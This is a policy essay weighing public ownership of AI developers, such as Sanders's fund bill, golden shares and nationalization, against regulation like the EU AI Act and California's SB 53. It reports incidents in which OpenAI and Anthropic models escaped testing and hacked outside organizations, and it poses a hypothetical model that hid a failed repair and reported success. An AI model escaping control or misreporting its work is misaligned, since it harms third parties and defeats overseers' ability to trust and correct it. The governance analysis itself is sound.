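The clause on competition may matter most for safety. It would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. This would stop the state from running the industry as a cartel, but release dates are a large part of how AI developers compete, so a request that all of them pause at once could well be illegal. Without the clause, a common owner might have been able to relieve each company's fear that rivals would overtake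 it during a pause. The commission could still apply the same safety standard to each company separately, though a court might decide that this also coordinated their competitive conduct.

Sanders has since proposed the missing powers in a separate bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. It would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Those powers do not depend on owning shares. The two bills could work together, with one setting limits and the other giving the public a voice in decisions within them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz understood their tax this way from the start.

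The fund bill, S. 4825, went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no further step as of August. It had no cosponsors at its introduction (Fortune, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

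## The case for regulating without owning

Sanders put the power to stop a dangerous model in a separate bill from the one that would create his fund. Opponents of public ownership think the state needs only powers of that kind. A law binds every developer, whoever owns it. Legislators debate it in public, and companies can challenge it in court. The officials who enforce it have no shares that would lose value as a result.

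### Why a careful owner may not be enough

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) bases his case for outside regulation on the history of tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids. Strine was chief justice of Delaware, whose courts settle many of the disputes between American shareholders and directors. Companies pay out profits for years, he argues, and shareholders keep the money even if the company never makes up for the harm its products did. He therefore rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else. He compares business to a soccer match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive.

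Strine does not discuss state ownership, but his comparison suggests a problem with it. If a fund made its own companies more careful, their rivals could cut corners and win their customers. A rule imposes the same delay on everyone. A statute can also make every developer pause at once. Sanders's bill might forbid his fund to arrange such a pause.

Strine also wants companies that use AI to face strict liability at first, so they would pay for the harm it caused even if they had been careful. He concedes that regulation is hard to achieve in the United States because companies can spend heavily on politics. This strengthens the case for ownership, since a public fund with enough seats on a developer's board could stop the company from lobbying against safety laws.

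### Opponents who want few rules

Many who reject public ownership do not want strong safety rules either. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) want the government to act as a regulator while markets allocate capital and private firms develop the technology. They want that regulator to do fairly little, first determining what existing law covers and then addressing specific problems such as fraud, civil rights abuses and cybersecurity. They also oppose a patchwork of state rules.

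Huddleston and DeHaven's main objection to public ownership is uncertainty about which developers will last. They liken AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, when nobody could have known which companies would survive, and recall a headline about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that owned shares in today's leading developers would have a reason to protect them from newcomers. This is a good argument against choosing winners, but it leaves open who should check a model that could cause great damage on the day of its release. Most of the existing law they rely on applies only after someone has been harmed.

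R Street, another free-market think tank, uses European history to argue that even a minority stake gives politicians control. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It then defeated the board's plan to keep one vote per share, with the help of a law that doubles the votes of long-term shareholders. When production of the Airbus A380 fell more than two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia.

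None of the three cases concerned safety, and the broadband example is weak because the Norwegian and Swedish states also owned large stakes in their main telephone companies. Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing, as R Street admits. The Renault case is the most convincing, but it also supports Sanders, since it shows that a state with a fifth of the shares can overrule a board.

David Sacks objects more to government power over AI than to government ownership. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that Sacks blamed the popularity of Sanders' bill on AI executives who had advertised the technology's risks without explaining its benefits. Sacks thought a central government AI would be worse than a central bank digital currency. The same objection would apply to a powerful regulator. As Trump's adviser, Sacks supported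 efforts to override state AI laws.

### Private inspectors

Dean Ball wants more oversight than Cato does, but doubts that a single public agency could keep up with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body would inspect them. In return for joining, certified developers could not be sued by victims for harm that other people caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own tests.

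Ball and Strine disagree about lawsuits. Ball points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. Strine thinks companies should not deploy technology they do not understand and then plead ignorance.

Companies that can choose their inspector may choose the most lenient one. Ball responds that if the commission revoked a negligent inspector's license, all of that inspector's clients would lose their protection at once, so developers would avoid inspectors with a bad reputation. But revocation would also penalize careful clients, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a body that certified most of the industry. Developers would also have little reason to join unless they feared lawsuits.

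### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act grants the widest powers. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

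The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the developer still makes the first judgment. Meta had not signed the code by May.

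California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise serious concerns. The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, so if a framework rules out releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, an early release would be illegal. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

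New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

No federal statute does the same. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the day Sanders announced his fund bill, provides for voluntary government review of models before release. In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Each violation could cost up to $250,000 a day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

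| Measure | Developers it covers | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California SB 53 | Mainly those with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | No |
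| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Those that volunteer | None | No |

### The first enforcement

Regulators soon had serious incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

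The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (Mills). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. It later asked both for more detail, including about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not fined anyone under these powers.

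The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts doubt it. The law also does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it, and OpenAI filed no official report about a separate incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

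California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, as the California Department of Justice reported in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Prosecutors can evidently investigate a developer even when its accident falls outside the AI law.

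The shortage of staff is harder to solve. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A public fund would also struggle to hire enough staff, particularly under Sanders's cap on salaries.

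### Whether rules can stop a release

Critics of the regulatory approach object that most of these laws require disclosure and few can stop a release. That is true of the American laws, but legislators tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but the final version omitted it after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt after SB 1047, also became weaker after industry lobbying. The obstacle was political resistance, and a bill to take half of the same companies would meet at least as much.

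Fines can also deter a release, but only if they are large. Suppose a delay would cost a company $2 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay. Christoph calculates that the EU could fine Alphabet more than €9 billion, or roughly $10 billion. Alphabet would save money by waiting if it thought the chance of the full fine was more than about one in five. A developer with $20 billion in sales would risk an EU fine of at most $600 million, so it would have more to fear from the EU's power to take the model off the market, though that power applies only within the EU.

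Some new bills would regulate development itself. In December, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which targets the five fastest-moving developers. It would cap the share of computing power they could devote to recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The act would also require independent checks of the developers' monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

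Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would pause advanced development, require federal approval before deployment and provide for prison sentences. It would need a definition of superintelligence that officials could apply to a model before deployment, and the new department would need experts able to apply it. A developer could also challenge the department's decision in court, whereas it would have little recourse if its own board voted to withhold a model.

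By sponsoring both bills, Sanders treats ownership and regulation as complements. If both passed, however, the government would be approving models whose profits it shared.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. That makes federal rules more likely, although Trump could veto them.

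### A tax or a taking

Ownership also faces a constitutional objection that rules mostly avoid. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven quote the law professor Ilya Somin, who calls seizing half the stock of major firms "a pretty obvious case of confiscation", whether or not Congress labels it a tax. If courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares. Sanders's office values them at about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

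Defenders of the bill reply that every tax takes property without compensation. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not limit the power to tax unless a levy is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. A 50% rate would not by itself show that the levy is confiscatory, since the top American income tax rate reached 94% in the 1940s.

The form of payment is a bigger problem. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices. The Court held that this was a taking and that the government owed compensation. Somin's side can argue that shares are property just as raisins are. The bill's defenders can answer that the raisin program was not a tax, and that investors would keep all their existing shares. But the investors' percentage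 stakes would halve, and the state would gain votes as well as revenue, so the measure looks less like an ordinary tax.

Even if the levy is a tax, it could be a "direct" tax, a category that includes taxes on property and that the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Income taxes are exempt, but this levy would not depend on a company's profits. Defenders would probably have to call it a tax on doing business in AI. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for an early corporate tax in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), but companies paid that tax in money, at 1% of their income.

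Regulation has constitutional limits too. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that people who design AI systems have free-speech rights in that work, so rules on what a model may tell its users could fail in court. A rule that delays a dangerous model is easier to defend against a takings claim, because it costs the developer money but leaves its property in private hands. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have weighed such losses against the rule's purpose, and governments usually win.

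## The cases for a small stake and for full public operation

A small voluntary stake would avoid the constitutional challenge that Sanders's bill will face, because a company that agrees to give away shares cannot easily claim that the government took them. OpenAI has suggested one that would give the government no say over the companies. Supporters of full public operation go further than Sanders and want the state to run the leading labs.

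### A fund that pays citizens

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a list of ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund could own shares in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund and did not mention shareholder votes when describing it.

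Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested a way to fill such a fund. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, he proposed that companies above a certain size pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay this tax and the fund kept them all, the fund would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of the company after *n* years. That is 7% after three years, 22% after ten, and just over half after 28, by which point Altman's tax would have taken as much as Sanders's.

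The stake under discussion in Washington is much smaller. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Deutscher (2026) calculated in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that, at the valuations of the time, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion and 5% of Anthropic $48.25 billion. If a fund holding both stakes paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $13, compared with the more than $1,000 that Sanders's office has promised.

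President Trump liked the idea, which he had described in June as "a partnership with the American public". Altman also met Sanders that month and told him that he supported public ownership in principle but not at 50%, according to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to a Reuters source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But Anthropic has argued for publicly provided investment accounts, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

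The OpenAI talks were "very preliminary" in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. By early December neither the government nor any developer had announced an agreement.

### What the Intel deal gave the government

The government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel is the obvious template. The government agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. It paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The government got no board seat or special right to information.

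Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against all others. It may vote as it likes only when a proposal would breach the deal, seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. These exceptions protect the government's interests as Intel's partner. Under the same terms at an AI developer, the government would have to vote against a shareholder proposal for independent safety tests if the board opposed it.

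Such a stake favors management. If 5% of the votes always go to the board, its opponents need 52.6% of the remaining votes to win. At Intel, they need about 55.5%. Nonvoting shares would avoid this problem.

The government also released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its obligations under the main grant agreement, and gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. A developer that offered shares might likewise expect lighter rules in return. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

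Under the Intel deal, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if, within five years, Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. With Intel's shares at $100, this right would be worth about $19 billion, mostly at the other shareholders' expense, so Intel has a strong reason to keep the business. An AI developer could grant a similar right that took effect if it released a model without the safeguards its own framework required. This would give the government influence over risk without voting its shares, although somebody would have to establish that the company had broken its framework.

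### Why its supporters want no safety role for the shares

Altman has written that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" while the labs develop the technology. On this view, Congress should regulate safety by law, and the shares only need to distribute money. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* asks Congress to build a national system on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. If a federal law failed, citizens would know whom to blame. A government that voted its shares would instead be setting rules for one company at a time, in private meetings.

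This division of labor depends on how good the rules are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a national framework whose main safeguard would be a mandatory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that evaluates models. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Under a framework like that, a government with a nonvoting 5% stake in the company could not stop a release it thought was dangerous.

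Critics add that the stake would make the government less willing to regulate. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI model. Washington was already making such decisions, and had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 days before news of the offer, as Tom's Hardware noted.

The money alone probably wouldn't change many government decisions. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose $4.3 billion on paper, a small amount in the federal budget. The government also takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already gains when companies grow.

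A bigger danger is that a stake makes officials politically attached to the company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in August 2025 that the government did not intend to meddle in Intel's business, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). He later called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times report cited by Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby thinks Altman hopes for similar help. An official who has spent a year recommending a company to customers would find it harder to announce that its newest model is dangerous.

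The fund's incentives also depend on what it owns. Suppose a reckless release adds $10 billion to a developer's value but lets hackers do $30 billion of damage to other companies. A fund that owns 5% of only the developer gains $500 million, while a fund that owns 5% of all the companies loses $1 billion. The broad fund that OpenAI described in April would therefore have better incentives than the 5% stakes in AI developers that Altman discussed in July.

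### A golden share limited to safety

A golden share that carried only vetoes over a short list of safety decisions could give the government power over risk without a financial interest in growth. It would work at SpaceX despite Musk's majority. Delaware law would also stop the company from amending away the share's special rights without the holder's consent.

Nobody seems to have published a full design for such a share. Avi-Yonah's call for a golden share in AI companies comes closest, but he means it for regulatory control in general. Deutscher reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would ask AI developers for a share like the one in U.S. Steel.

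The list of vetoes would be the hardest part to write. It would probably include releasing a model in the highest risk tier, publishing its weights, and weakening the company's safety framework. But OpenAI rates its own models, so it could avoid the veto by rating a model one tier lower. The holder of the share would need the test results and the authority to rate models itself. Under Intel's terms, which include no right to information, the veto would be useless.

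The veto would also need a time limit, because without one an official could block a product by never answering. But with a limit of, say, 30 days, an understaffed office would let dangerous models through by default. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in a deadline for government tests.

A developer would also have to agree to the share. Unlike U.S. Steel, AI developers have no merger waiting for the government's approval, so Congress might have to force them to accept it. A Congress willing to do that could simply require federal approval for releases at every company.

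### Turning the labs into public agencies

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go much further. Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) is a data scientist. They argue that the founders of both companies feared what commercial AI developers would do, and that the market then turned them into commercial AI developers. If investors lose faith in the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the federal government to take them over and split each in two. Public laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers and charge regulated prices, as water companies do.

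They expect this to make AI safer mainly by changing its purpose. A public laboratory would not need to impress investors with ever larger training runs, so the government could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. Researchers who now compete would cooperate, and they would build useful tools rather than try to create an artificial general intelligence that could replace people. The models would also be open and transparent. If that means publishing the weights, a dangerous release could be irreversible.

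Waiting for a crash, as Schneier and Sanders propose, is a problem for safety because the most dangerous releases may come during the boom, when companies have the most money to spend on training. Waiting would make the plan cheaper, since buying the two companies at their July 2026 valuations would have cost about $1.8 trillion. But investors had not rejected them by December, and Anthropic had gone public in November.

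The government might also not keep its ownership. Patterson recalled that it took about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG in the 2008 crisis. It had sold both stakes by about 2013 and lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors. A new administration could sell the laboratories back to investors just as quickly.

Staff might also leave. Schneier and Sanders want pay in line with the civil service, and say that employees who object can go elsewhere. If the best researchers went to Google or Meta, the public laboratories would fall behind, and the most capable models would again be in private hands. The government could avoid this by owning an AI laboratory on the same terms as the Energy Department's national laboratories. Private contractors and universities run nearly all of these, including Los Alamos, and their employees are not civil servants, so an AI laboratory run this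 way could pay its researchers more than the civil service does.

### One national project

Other proposals would put the most advanced work into a single project. In a 2023 essay for the Financial Times, the investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where researchers would do all the work on superhuman AI. This work would be illegal everywhere else, and companies could sell the results only once researchers had proved them safe. The plan addresses some dangers that a shareholder cannot, because developers in the same country would no longer race each other and the state would have one site to protect from spies instead of several.

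*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws on expert interviews to propose seven safety features for a government project of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a looser version, a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments, along with domestic regulation and international bodies modeled on those for nuclear energy. Training a frontier model takes so much money and so many chips that governments would need to deal with only five to ten companies.

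A national project would not necessarily be careful. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Managers trying to beat China would have as much reason to skip tests as managers trying to beat a rival company. The R Street Institute, in *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, argues that frontier AI needs speed, competition for talent and tolerance for risk, and that governments are bad at all of these. Supporters of a public project would willingly give up some speed and most of the tolerance for risk, but the project would still need to attract talented people.

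The strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate so much power in a few hands. In a 2024 essay, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson gave this as their main reason for opposing a single Western project. They thought its effects on security and on the race with China were uncertain. Today an engineer who thinks her employer is reckless can move to a rival, outsiders can compare companies' models, and the government can investigate them all. If the government ran the only project, the engineer would have no rival to move to, and the investigators would work for the same president as the people they were investigating.

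Washington may never fully nationalize the AI labs. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will gain control over them gradually, by combining many smaller powers, and nationalize them fully only as a last resort. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* dates the start of this process to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

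## What an owner can order that a regulator cannot

The Biden administration obtained safety test results from developers without owning a share in any of them. Ownership would add to such powers only where laws and contracts leave gaps, because an owner can decide whatever no one else has the right to decide. Economists have studied these gaps for about forty years, partly to work out when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a company to do so.

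### Why ownership matters when contracts have gaps

A contract is incomplete when it does not cover a situation that later arises. A prison company can promise to serve three meals a day, but nobody can list in advance every occasion on which a guard may use force. If the contract gives no answer, the company that controls the prison decides. Economists call this power a residual control right and define ownership mainly as holding it.

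In 1987 the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that the main practical difference between public and private provision is how easily the government can step in later. They described ideal conditions under which a government could auction the right to provide a service and pay the winner the full social value of the result. The winner could then profit only by doing what the government wanted, so a private company would do as well as a public one. For an AI developer, the payment would have to fall by the full cost of any harm from a release, but nobody can calculate that cost beforehand, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

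*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes what happens when the government cannot specify quality. It treats regulation as another incomplete contract, so its argument applies to rules as well as purchases.

In their theory, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the public. Improving quality brings a gain of *β*(*i*) after the cost of the change. The contract is too vague for either change to break it. Society gains

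*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, so he keeps the savings and ignores the damage. To get paid for better quality, he has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. He therefore maximizes

*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A public manager needs permission for both changes. The government could also replace him and still use some of his ideas, so he can bargain only over the fraction *λ* of their value that depends on him. He maximizes

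(*λ*/2) × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

He takes the damage into account, but has less reason to try anything new.

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c* = 12√*e* and does *b* = 8√*e* of damage, while effort *i* on quality produces a gain of *β* = 8√*i*. A private manager puts 36 into cutting costs, which saves 72 and does 48 of damage, so society loses 12 after counting his effort. He puts 4 into quality, which produces a gain of 16, or 12 after his effort, so society breaks even overall. A public manager with *λ* = ½ gets a quarter of each gain, net of damage, and puts little effort into either, but society ends up 8.75 better off.

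| | Net gain from cost cuts | Net gain from better quality | Total | Total if quality ideas are worth twice as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 4 | 16 | 20 | 68 |
| Private manager | −12 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Public manager, *λ* = ½ | 1.75 | 7 | 8.75 | 29.75 |
| Public manager, *λ* = 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 51 |

The general result is that private ownership always costs less, but quality may be better or worse. Public ownership is better when the harm from cost cuts nearly equals the savings and either new ideas for improving quality matter little or public employees have strong incentives to produce them.

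The evidence from prisons is thin. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At an immigration detention center in New Jersey, the contractor ESMOR saved money by hiring former warehouse guards, as its contract allowed. It also gave them less training than the contract required, and the immigration service failed to enforce the terms. When detainees rioted in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Public ownership would have let the immigration service set the hiring standards that the contract lacked, but the same agency that failed to supervise ESMOR would have had to supervise the guards.

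### How well the theory fits frontier AI

AI safety fits the theory because new models can misbehave in ways that no lawmaker foresaw. Skipping two weeks of tests may also expose strangers to harm far greater than the company's savings. Hart and colleagues assume that savings always exceed damage, so the case for public control is stronger than in their model where a release could do more harm than it earns.

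They also think governments should conduct foreign policy themselves, because plans change so often that a private contractor could demand more money each time. Decisions about AI releases may be similar, since officials' view of acceptable risk can change with each new model.

Competition can protect quality when buyers can judge it. Customers can see whether an AI model writes good code, but they cannot easily tell whether it will occasionally deceive them. Hackers may also use the model against people who never bought it.

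Other features of AI favor private ownership. Hart and colleagues prefer private weapons makers because the government can specify performance precisely and because new designs are so important. AI is also advancing quickly, and much of what makes it safer is invention, such as better methods for detecting deception. If evaluators could test AI safety as exactly as they test missiles, a rule would achieve most of what ownership would.

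Weak incentives may be less of a problem than the theory suggests, because leading AI researchers are hard to replace. In the example, a public manager who cannot be replaced (*λ* = 1) does better than a private one even when quality ideas are worth twice as much. But Hart and colleagues assume that the manager and the government are partly tied to each other, whereas AI researchers can leave for a rival that pays more.

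In *Privatization and incentives*, Laffont and Tirole (1990) argue that managers of a state-owned company invest less because the government can redirect their investments toward social goals. Managers of a regulated private company answer to both shareholders and regulators, and each weakens the incentives that the other provides. A researcher at a half-public AI developer could face both problems, since the public fund might shelve a year of her work while private investors pressed her to finish sooner. Answering to several parties also has an advantage. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favors several partly independent centers of control over frontier AI, which could watch one another.

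Hart and colleagues mostly assume that the owner runs the business, which is untrue of large AI developers. They argue that outside shareholders and managers would still cut costs too much, because they can share the savings. Under Sanders's Act, investors with that incentive to cut costs would own half the shares, and a fund that also had to promote public safety would own the other half.

### A deceptive model, two weeks before release

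Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model in 14 days. An accurate test shows that the model, after failing to repair a program, altered the records to hide its failure and reported success. The managers expect such behavior to be rare in ordinary use and want to keep the release date, unlike OpenAI's managers, who shelved a model in September 2026 after disappointing alignment tests.

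| Arrangement | Who learns of the result | Who can stop the release | How fast | Legal ground | Who can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-owning fund | Directors, if managers tell them or they ask | A majority of the board | A day or two, or never if the board ties | The board's authority over the company | Shareholders, with little hope |
| Licensing regulator | Officials, if the law makes the developer report it | The agency | At once, if a release needs approval | The licensing law | The developer, in court |
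| Golden share with a release veto | The holder, if the share's terms give access | The holder | At once | The company's charter | The company, on narrow grounds |
| 5% non-voting stake | Probably nobody in government | At most a court | Weeks or months | The duty to balance public benefit and profit | Whichever side loses |

If a public fund owned half of an AI developer, the company's managers would be the first to know about a safety problem. Directors can go to Delaware courts to enforce their right to see the company's records, but they have to know what to ask for. Citizens would probably hear nothing, because the U.S. Senate text of Sanders's Act does not require the commission's yearly report on its boardroom work to reveal a company's material non-public information.

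If the fund had elected the whole board, the directors could typically meet on about a day's notice and order the chief executive to wait. The Act's legal protection for the fund's representatives also covers the board's action as a whole, so a lawsuit against the delay would need other grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

If the board tied, the model would ship, since holding up budgets is unlikely to change the managers' minds within 14 days. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, proposes avoiding this problem through "democratic board control" with 50% of the board plus one.

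**The licensing regulator.** The effect of a license depends heavily on its design, as two ballot initiatives proposed in California show. According to the California Attorney General's summaries, one would require public benefit companies and nonprofits to get a commission's approval before substantially expanding their AI's capabilities. Applied to releases, such a rule would keep the deceptive model off the market until the agency had finished its review. The companion proposal would require only notice, though the commission could limit the expansion if the company's safety plan was inadequate. Under that rule, an understaffed agency might let the model through.

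Both proposals concern growth in capabilities, so the commission might have to decide before anyone had run the test that exposed the deception. A law that covered releases would avoid this problem, but it would also have to require the right test results. If it required only results on cyberattacks and weapons, the managers could lawfully withhold the evidence of deception.

The agency would need reasons that fit the statute, because the developer could sue and a federal court would overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or exceeded the agency's powers. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the refusal might fail if the statute's list of dangers left out deception. Congress could instead let the agency refuse any release that posed an unacceptable risk, which would give the state the residual control right over releases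 without owning any shares. Hart and colleagues concede that the right to use an asset may matter more than legal ownership, and The Cairo Review argues that the precise question about nationalization is who holds release authority and other decision rights.

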